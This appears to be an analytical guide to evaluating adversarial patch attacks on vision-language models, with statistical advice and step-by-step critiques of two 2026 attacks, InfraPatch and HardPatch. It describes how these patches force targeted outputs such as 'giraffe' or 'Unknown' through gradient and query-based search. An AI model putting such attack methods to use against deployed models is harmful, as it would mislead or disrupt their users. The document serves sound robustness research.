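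Suppose patches from the same attack have an average success rate of 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between patches. If a researcher tests one patch on 1,000 images, the choice of images adds a standard error of about 1.4 points, which brings the total to about 10.1. Testing that patch on 10,000 images only lowers the total to 10.0. If the researcher instead splits the original 1,000 images among five patches, testing each on a different 200, the total falls to about 4.7. Patches can vary more than this example assumes, as the "polecat" patches of Croce and colleagues varied by 32.3 points.

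A researcher can also compare two attacks across target classes by making a patch for each class with both attacks. If the attacks are equally strong, the chance that one or the other wins on every class is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.3%, with five classes and 3.1% with six. Winning on all five classes is therefore limited evidence that an attack is stronger, even if the researcher tested each patch on thousands of images.

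Repeated prompts don't provide independent evidence either, because an image that fools the model under one question often fools it under another. If n images each receive m prompts, and the correlation between two results for the same image is ρ, the data are worth roughly

n · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests. For 200 images, ten prompts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 364 rather than 2,000.

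A cluster bootstrap takes this into account. The researcher draws images at random with replacement, keeps all the results for each drawn image together, recomputes the gap between the attacks, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval. *Read, Then Shade?* resamples scenes this way. For universal patches, the researcher would resample the patches as well as the images, which requires several patches per attack.

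### Reporting the spread between runs

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, from August 2026, is a good model for reporting variation. The researchers attacked four open VLMs with whole-image noise, using 1,000 pairs of source and target images. For every model and pixel bound, they give the mean success rate over four runs and state that the number after ± is the standard deviation. These are the rates at the smallest bound, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1:

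| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 ± 1.1% | 9.2 ± 0.8% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.79 ± 0.08% | 41.15 ± 1.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 ± 0.07% | 26.4 ± 1.3% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 ± 1.3% | 2.0 ± 0.4% |

The deviations help readers avoid reading too much into small changes. Doubling the bound from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered the targeted rate on Granite-Vision from 47.1% to 45.9%, but the deviations are 2.1 and 2.4 points, so the drop is probably noise.

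The researchers don't specify what changed between runs. Their targeted attack starts from the unmodified image and has no random step, so the variation must come from something else, such as new image pairs, sampled answers or inconsistent judging. Drawing 1,000 new pairs for each run would alone produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points at a success rate of 47%, which is close to the reported values. Researchers testing patches can use the same format and state whether each run used a new patch, new images or only new answers. The EDPA study also doesn't specify what changed between its three seeds.

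### Ceiling effects

When two attacks both succeed almost every time, their success rates can differ only slightly, even if one attack is much better. This ceiling effect also applies when comparing models. In the August 2026 results, the untargeted attack succeeds 99.8% of the time on both Granite-Vision and FastVLM, but their rates under the targeted attack are almost 15 points apart. Very low rates cause the opposite problem, a floor effect. Two attacks that each reach 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision may differ greatly on a model that is easier to attack.

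A ceiling effect limits the comparison of EDPA, UADA and UPA on the original OpenVLA. Their average failure rates differ by only 2.6 points, which the researchers describe as marginal. Running more attempts would make the estimate of this gap more precise but couldn't make the gap much larger. There is a little more room for a difference on the Object suite, where EDPA caused every attempt to fail, compared with 92.5% for UADA and 92.1% for UPA.

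Fine-tuning the encoder removed the ceiling effect and changed the order, putting UADA first at 78.3%, ahead of EDPA at 65.8% and UPA at 61.4%. But the researchers fine-tuned the encoder on EDPA patches, which favours UADA and UPA, so the result doesn't show that UADA is the strongest attack in general. A fairer way to lower the rates would be to use smaller patches on the original model. The researchers varied EDPA's patch size from 2% to 10% of the image and found that larger patches caused more failures, but they didn't test UADA and UPA at those sizes. Running all three at 2%, with several patches per attack, could reveal differences that don't show up with the 50×50 patches.

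## Two published comparisons checked step by step

This section applies the checks to two papers from 2026. One introduces InfraPatch, an attack on infrared models, and reports success rates with stated denominators. The other introduces HardPatch and reports average similarity scores. The checks run in the same order for both: setting, baselines, area and pixel range, budget, metric, controls and uncertainty. Numbers marked "calculated" are derived from published figures but don't appear in the papers.

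### InfraPatch: setting and baselines

InfraPatch, from September 2026, is a white-box, per-image, targeted attack on vision-language models that interpret infrared images. It was tested on ten such models, made by lightly fine-tuning open ones, including CLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, on synthetic infrared data. The test images were 300 photographs from 30 object categories, converted to infrared style with an image-generation model. The target answer is always "giraffe", which is not one of the 30 categories.

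The attack tries a square greyscale patch at five positions, updating its pixels ten times at each, then makes up to 290 more updates at the most promising position. For captions, the loss favours the phrase "a giraffe", and for yes-or-no questions, the answer "Yes". For classification, it pulls the image embedding toward the giraffe caption and suppresses the original class and other rivals.

The main baselines are HCB, AdvIB and AdvIC, three attacks that other researchers built to hide pedestrians from infrared detectors. The InfraPatch team replaced the detector loss with one for the giraffe, but kept each attack's shapes and gradient-free search. They also optimised their own patch at one random position per image, with three random seeds. These are the targeted success rates, with 95% Wilson intervals for InfraPatch:

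| Model and task | Valid images | HCB | AdvIB | AdvIC | Random position, optimised | InfraPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, classification | 165 | 4.2% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 88.5% | 95.2% (90.7–97.5%) |
| BLIP-2, captions | 300 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% | 75.7% | 86.0% (81.6–89.5%) |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes or no | 286 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 14.7% | 99.9% | 100% (98.7–100%) |

Most of InfraPatch's success comes from optimising pixels with gradients, which masked PGD already does, and the position search adds less. InfraPatch looks seven to twelve times as strong as the best infrared baseline (calculated), but it beats the same patch optimised at a random position by only 6.67 percentage points on CLIP, 10.33 on BLIP-2 and 0.12 on LLaVA-1.5, where the gap corresponds to a single failure in 858 attempts (calculated).

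The random-position patch still uses InfraPatch's loss, so the paper has no plain masked PGD baseline. Such a baseline might do well. Success on CLIP rose from 95.2% to 97.6% when the researchers removed the term that suppresses the original class, and to 96.4% when they removed the term for rival classes instead. These changes amount to four and two images (calculated), too few to show that the simpler losses are better. Removing the pull toward the giraffe caption lowered success to 92.7%. Running masked PGD at the same positions, with only the target's log-probability as the loss, would test whether the more elaborate loss helps.

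Unlike InfraPatch, the infrared baselines don't use gradients and can make only simple dark shapes. AdvIB places seven black squares described by 21 numbers, AdvIC draws two black curves described by 12 numbers, and HCB repeats one 3×3 pattern of dark cells at four positions. InfraPatch can choose 2,500 separate grey values in a 50×50 patch. The researchers say their comparison tests each complete combination of shape and search method, so it can't show which of the two differences matters more.

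An earlier attack suggests that simple dark shapes can succeed without gradients, at least for an easier goal. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presented UCGP, a universal, untargeted patch for infrared VLMs. The patch consists of black curved lines on a 5×5 grid. A gradient-free search over 50 candidates and 100 generations looks for a pattern that moves the image embeddings away from those of ordinary pictures of people. On OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the patch made the model miss the person in 94.3% of 300 images, compared with 20.3% for an adapted version of HCB. On three other CLIP-like models, its success rate was between 34.3% and 61.7%.

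InfraPatch doesn't include UCGP among its baselines. UCGP's attacker sees the image embeddings, and any wrong class counts as success, so its 94.3% is not comparable with InfraPatch's 95.2%. A version of UCGP with the giraffe as its target would be a more informative infrared baseline than HCB. Optimising the InfraPatch square with Patch-RS, which uses only output scores, could also separate the effect of gradients from that of free pixel values.

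### InfraPatch: area, pixel range and budget

The InfraPatch comparison matches area carefully. The patch covers 4.98% of the image at both input sizes, 224×224 and 336×336 pixels. The baselines have a nominal budget of 5%, but their shapes can overlap or extend past the edge of the image, so some covered less. To see whether that could matter, we can look at how InfraPatch performs at other sizes:

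| Patch | CLIP | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfraPatch, about 3% | 92.7% | 76.7% | 100% |
| InfraPatch, about 5% | 95.2% | 86.0% | 100% |
| InfraPatch, about 7% | 97.0% | 89.7% | 100% |
| Random position, about 5% | 88.5% | 75.7% | 99.9% |

Even at 3%, InfraPatch does far better than any infrared baseline at a nominal 5%, so a modest loss of area can't explain the baselines' low rates. On CLIP and BLIP-2, a 3% patch placed by the position search does at least as well as a 5% patch at a random position, with about 39% fewer pixels (calculated). Results on LLaVA-1.5 are at their ceiling throughout, so they don't show whether area or position matters for that model, though tests with patches of 1% or less might.

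Area is easier to match than pixel range. InfraPatch can use any shade of grey, while AdvIB and AdvIC use only black, and HCB uses a single dark grey. That restriction suits their original purpose, since someone has to build these attacks from cold material and wear them. InfraPatch is purely digital and is optimised without random transformations. Restricting it to two shades would show how much of its lead depends on fine detail that an infrared camera might not record.

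The researchers state that the infrared comparison is neither query-matched nor compute-matched. AdvIB could test up to 1,100 candidates, AdvIC 500 and HCB 300. InfraPatch could make up to 340 gradient updates, or about 680 forward and backward passes if each update needs one of each (calculated). By that count, AdvIB had the largest budget but no gradients to guide its search. AdvIC did better than AdvIB on all three models with less than half as many candidates, so the number of candidates isn't the only thing limiting the baselines. Still, HCB's search ran for only three iterations, and AdvIB's and AdvIC's for ten. Doubling the iterations would show whether the searches had converged.

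The researchers also say that their comparison with the random-position patch is not strictly compute-matched, because InfraPatch could use 340 updates and the baseline 300. The difference may matter less than it sounds. If InfraPatch continues from the pixels already optimised at the chosen position, the finished patch has received 10 + 290 = 300 updates, the same as the baseline (calculated). The other 40 went to the four rejected positions. Giving the random-position patch 340 updates would show whether those extra 40 matter. A more demanding baseline would also choose one of five positions after ten updates at each, but would pick the five at random instead of using whatever rule InfraPatch uses to propose them.

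### InfraPatch: success rule, controls and uncertainty

The InfraPatch paper uses a separate success rule for each task. A classifier must rank "giraffe" first, a caption must contain the target phrase, and LLaVA must change a clear "no" to a clear "yes". All success rates are clean-conditioned, and the paper gives the number of valid images for each model.

Of the 300 clean images, CLIP classified only 165 correctly, OpenCLIP only 132, and EVA-CLIP 180. InfraPatch succeeded on all 132 of OpenCLIP's images and on 92.8% of EVA-CLIP's 180, but the two sets contain different images, so these rates don't show that OpenCLIP is less robust to the attack. Recomputing both rates on the images that both models classify correctly would fix this without new attacks.

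The 100% rates for LLaVA have a different weakness, which is that they don't show whether the patch made the model detect a giraffe or answer "Yes" to every question. The researchers asked only whether there was a giraffe in the image, and optimised the patch for the answer "Yes". Asking whether the same patched images contain an elephant, when they don't, would distinguish the two. If the model still answers "Yes", the patch has biased its answers towards "Yes" rather than made it detect a giraffe.

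The paper includes two unoptimised patches of equal area as controls, one random greyscale and one placed at the centre. Neither produced the target on any valid image for the three models in the table. With no successes in 165 trials, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 2.3% (calculated). Covering the object or adding a random texture therefore explains almost none of the targeted success.

InfraPatch has no control with a picture of a giraffe or the printed word "giraffe". A picture could matter because a giraffe's coat is a dark pattern that a small patch can imitate. Hu and colleagues did not optimise their grid for a particular target, but CLIP labelled several of the patched people in their examples as giraffes or zebras. This is only weak evidence that "giraffe" is an easy target, because their CLIP was separately fine-tuned on infrared images. InfraPatch was tested only with "giraffe"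 as the target, and repeating the experiment with ten or more target classes would show whether its rates are typical.

Sampling error can't explain the lead over the infrared baselines. Their highest rate, AdvIC's 14.7% on LLaVA, has an interval of only 11.1% to 19.3% (calculated). The lead over random placement is smaller, but the failure counts allow a rough McNemar test. On CLIP, InfraPatch failed on 8 images and the random-position patch on an average of 19, so their outcomes can differ on at most 27 images. The difference of 11 failures gives a statistic of at least 11²/27, or 4.5. On BLIP-2, the minimum is 31²/115, or 8.4. Both exceed the usual threshold of 3.84 if the average of the three random-position runs is treated as one run. The paper gives no spread across seeds for the full attack, so that should be run with three seeds as well.

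InfraPatch provides evidence that a greyscale patch covering 5% of a synthetic infrared image can usually make these models report a giraffe when the attacker has access to their gradients, and that the complete position search improves success on CLIP and BLIP-2. InfraPatch doesn't claim that the patch works on real sensor images, on models it wasn't made for, or on many images at once. It also notes that its results can't separate weaknesses in the original models from those introduced by fine-tuning. Attacking the models before fine-tuning, on the same images, would help separate the two.

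### HardPatch: setting and baselines

HardPatch is also a per-image attack, but its attacker sees only the model's text. Ai and colleagues published it online in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in June 2026. The figures here come from their November preprint. The attack has four steps:

1. Divide the image into a 7×7 grid, cover one cell at a time, and measure how much the model's answer changes.
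2. Rank the cells from the one with the largest effect to the one with the smallest.
3. Put noise in the top cell. Add many small random noises to it, query the model with each, and combine the results to estimate a direction that improves the attack.
4. If the answer still isn't close enough to the target text after 100 such updates, continue with the next cell, up to a total of four.

For a targeted attack, "close enough" means a similarity above 0.8, and the main target is "Unknown". The comparison table has nine baselines, including Brown and colleagues' patch, AnyDoor, several whole-image transfer attacks and two older query-based attacks. HardPatch scores highest on every model and image set, beating the strongest baseline, which varies, by 0.049 to 0.096 (calculated). Some baselines use gradients, so HardPatch outscored them with less information about the model.

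The table doesn't include two patches that Ai and colleagues cite but don't use as baselines. One is the universal patch from *Pandora's Box*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues, which also uses only the model's text. *Pandora's Box* shares several models, image sets and the target "Unknown" with the paper by Ai and colleagues. The other is the camouflaged patch by Liu, Chen and Hu, which also needs no access to the model's internals. Here are the average similarities over three tasks, where the published scores allow a comparison with the universal patch. The HardPatch averages for DALL-E are calculated.

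| Images and model | Best baseline in the HardPatch paper | Universal patch of 2024 | HardPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, BLIP-2 | 0.784 | 0.814 | 0.841 |
| MS-COCO, MiniGPT-4 | 0.795 | 0.841 | 0.845 |
| MS-COCO, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.865 |
| DALL-E, BLIP-2 | Not tested | 0.824 | 0.830 |
| DALL-E, MiniGPT-4 | Not tested | 0.838 | 0.842 |
| DALL-E, LLaVA-1.5 | Not tested | 0.837 | 0.832 |

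On the MS-COCO images, the universal patch scores higher than every baseline in the HardPatch paper. HardPatch leads it by at most 0.035, and the two are nearly equal on the DALL-E images. The universal patch, which is the older attack, has a harder task because it must use the same patch on every image. The comparison is only suggestive because the scores come from separate papers. A direct test would run both attacks on the same images, in per-image and universal forms, with the same query limit.

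The two papers report identical clean-image scores, to three decimal places, in all 18 cases where they use the same model and image set. That would make sense if they used the same images, prompts and text encoder, or if the later paper reused the earlier measurements. But Liu, Yang and colleagues name Sentence-BERT as their text encoder, while Ai and colleagues name CLIP. A difference in encoder would probably have little effect on HardPatch's results, because changing the encoder moved its ImageNet scores by at most 0.007. Rescoring the clean and attacked answers with one encoder would remove any doubt about its effect.

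### HardPatch: area and pixel range

The HardPatch paper doesn't list the areas of the patch baselines in its comparison table. HardPatch can cover 4/49, or 8.2%, of the image. With a limit of two cells, or 4.1%, its averages on MS-COCO are 0.748 for BLIP-2, 0.739 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.745 for LLaVA-1.5 (calculated). These are 0.013 to 0.050 higher than the averages for the patch of Brown and colleagues, but lower than AnyDoor's on all three models. The ranking therefore depends on how large the baselines were, and rerunning all the patch attacks at 4% and 8% of the image would settle it.

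Ai and colleagues also changed the grid size. They describe the scores as similar, but four cells cover 16% of the image on a 5×5 grid and only 4.9% on a 9×9 grid. The table below combines this test with the one that limits the number of cells. The areas, the query allowances, and the average scores over four models and three tasks on MS-COCO are all calculated.

| Grid | Maximum cells | Area | Most queries the settings allow | Average similarity |
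|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 1 | 2.0% | 20,049 | 0.655 |
| 7×7 | 2 | 4.1% | 40,049 | 0.745 |
| 7×7 | 3 | 6.1% | 60,049 | 0.814 |
| 9×9 | 4 | 4.9% | 80,081 | 0.832 |
| 7×7 | 4 | 8.2% | 80,049 | 0.845 |
| 5×5 | 4 | 16.0% | 80,025 | 0.855 |

Four small cells covering 4.9% do better than three larger ones covering 6.1%. This may be because a patch split into more pieces reaches more of the image, or because each additional cell adds 100 updates. Among runs with four cells, more than tripling the area raises the score by only 0.023. An experiment with one, two and four cells, each limited to 400 updates in total, would separate the effect of area from that of extra optimisation.

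The pixel bound used in the baseline comparison is uncertain. The table's caption gives 8/255 "for fair comparison", while the setup description gives 16/255 for most experiments. HardPatch's six scores in this table match, to three decimals, the averages of the three task scores in the paper's main results table (calculated). Rerunning the attack at half the bound would be very unlikely to reproduce all six. Either the main results also used 8/255, or HardPatch's row in the comparison used a different bound from the one in the caption.

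If the baselines were limited to 8/255 and HardPatch to 16/255, HardPatch could change each pixel twice as much. Running HardPatch at 8/255 and the baselines at 16/255 would allow a comparison at both bounds. The researchers should also specify what the bound is relative to. In a control experiment, they list the full attack as a mask plus a perturbation. If the noise goes on top of a blanked-out cell, the bound doesn't keep pixels close to their original values, and the attack has more freedom than whole-image noise with the same nominal limit.

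### HardPatch: budget

The settings and the reported query counts are hard to reconcile. Each of the 49 cells needs one query to measure its effect. The attack can then make 100 updates in each of up to four cells, with 200 random noises per update. If each noise requires one query, the total is at most

49 + 4 × 100 × 200 = 80,049

queries per image (calculated). One table gives 150 queries for the attack, and another gives 100 to 300 forward passes. Stopping early could explain a total well below the maximum, but not 150. The 49 masked images and a single update already require 249 queries.

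One possible explanation is that the reported figures count each batch of 200 noises as one query. Finishing one cell would then take 49 + 100 = 149 queries, very close to the reported 150, and finishing all four would take 449. This is only a guess based on the arithmetic. If it is right, the figures greatly understate the cost for someone who pays a commercial provider for each image, because the 149 queries would contain 20,049 images. Another possibility is that the figures come from a smaller setting than the one in the setup description.

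The reported times leave the question open. One table gives running times of 2.4 minutes for HardPatch, 3.5 for the patch of Brown and colleagues, and 2.6 for AnyDoor. A later table gives 3 to 10 seconds on one GPU, with about 0.1 seconds for a single answer. At 0.1 seconds each, 80,049 separate queries would take more than two hours (calculated). Processing several noises at once would be faster, and the 2.4 minutes may cover more than one image or task. Publishing the number of images submitted in each run, with the median and range, would settle the question.

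The query count also affects the comparison with the universal patch, which took 70,000 queries in total. If HardPatch takes a few hundred queries per image, it uses fewer queries than the universal patch for attacking a small number of images. If it takes tens of thousands per image, the universal patch uses fewer after a handful of images.

### HardPatch: metric, controls and uncertainty

In the main results, HardPatch's average similarity to the target ranges from 0.802 to 0.880. Clean images already score 0.368 to 0.517, so the attack roughly doubles the score. Because the attack stops once an answer passes 0.8, many successful answers may score only slightly above that. A stronger attack with the same stopping rule might finish sooner without a higher average, which could partly explain why HardPatch and the universal patch score so similarly.

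These averages are compatible with very different success rates. Suppose failed attacks score 0.45, about the same as clean images. An average of 0.841 would then mean a success rate of 71% if every successful answer scored 1.0, and 87% if they scored 0.9 (calculated). If every answer scored 0.841, the success rate would be 100%. The paper also has an "attack success" column in one table, where HardPatch scores 0.81, but it doesn't explain whether this is a share of images or another average. Since the attack checks every answer against the threshold, the researchers could report the share that passed without rerunning anything.

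HardPatch's averages on other models are lower. It scored 0.814 on Qwen2-VL and 0.798 on Intern-VL, more than 0.1 above the best baseline on each. It scored 0.759 on GPT-4V and 0.772 on Claude 3.5, both older commercial models, but the paper gives no baseline or clean scores for either. HardPatch was also tested with other target texts, which is more reassuring than InfraPatch's use of a single target. For "I am sorry", "I do not know", "I cannot answer" and "Bomb", its averages on MS-COCO ranged from 0.775 to 0.878.

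Ai and colleagues also tested whether the attack works by hiding part of the image. Covering the selected cells without optimised noise gave an average similarity of 0.463 to 0.478, compared with calculated averages of 0.431 to 0.451 for clean images. Covering therefore accounts for about 7% to 8% of the attack's gain over clean images. In the untargeted test, similarity to the original answers stayed at or above 0.909 when the cells were covered, but fell to between 0.538 and 0.557 under the full attack. This is good evidence against occlusion as the main explanation. Testing a patch of random noise under the same bound would show whether an unusual texture contributes.

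The paper gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of images, so the uncertainty of its leads over the baselines can't be calculated. Suppose the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of 0.15. With separate images for each attack, the difference between two average scores would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.042 with 100 images per attack and about 0.013 with 1,000. A lead of 0.049 would barely exceed the first margin but easily exceed the second. Because the attacks presumably used the same images, a paired bootstrap of the score differences would be more precise.

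The most convincing comparison in the HardPatch paper is between the attack and a version of it that chooses cells in random order instead of ranking them. With random order, the average score on MS-COCO fell from 0.845 to 0.702 (calculated), and the score dropped for every model and task. If both versions used the same bound and number of updates, as the description suggests, measuring the cells' effects helps the search, regardless of how the baselines were bounded. Showing that HardPatch is better than earlier patch attacks still requires a rerun with equal areas, bounds and query limits, and with the universal patch included.
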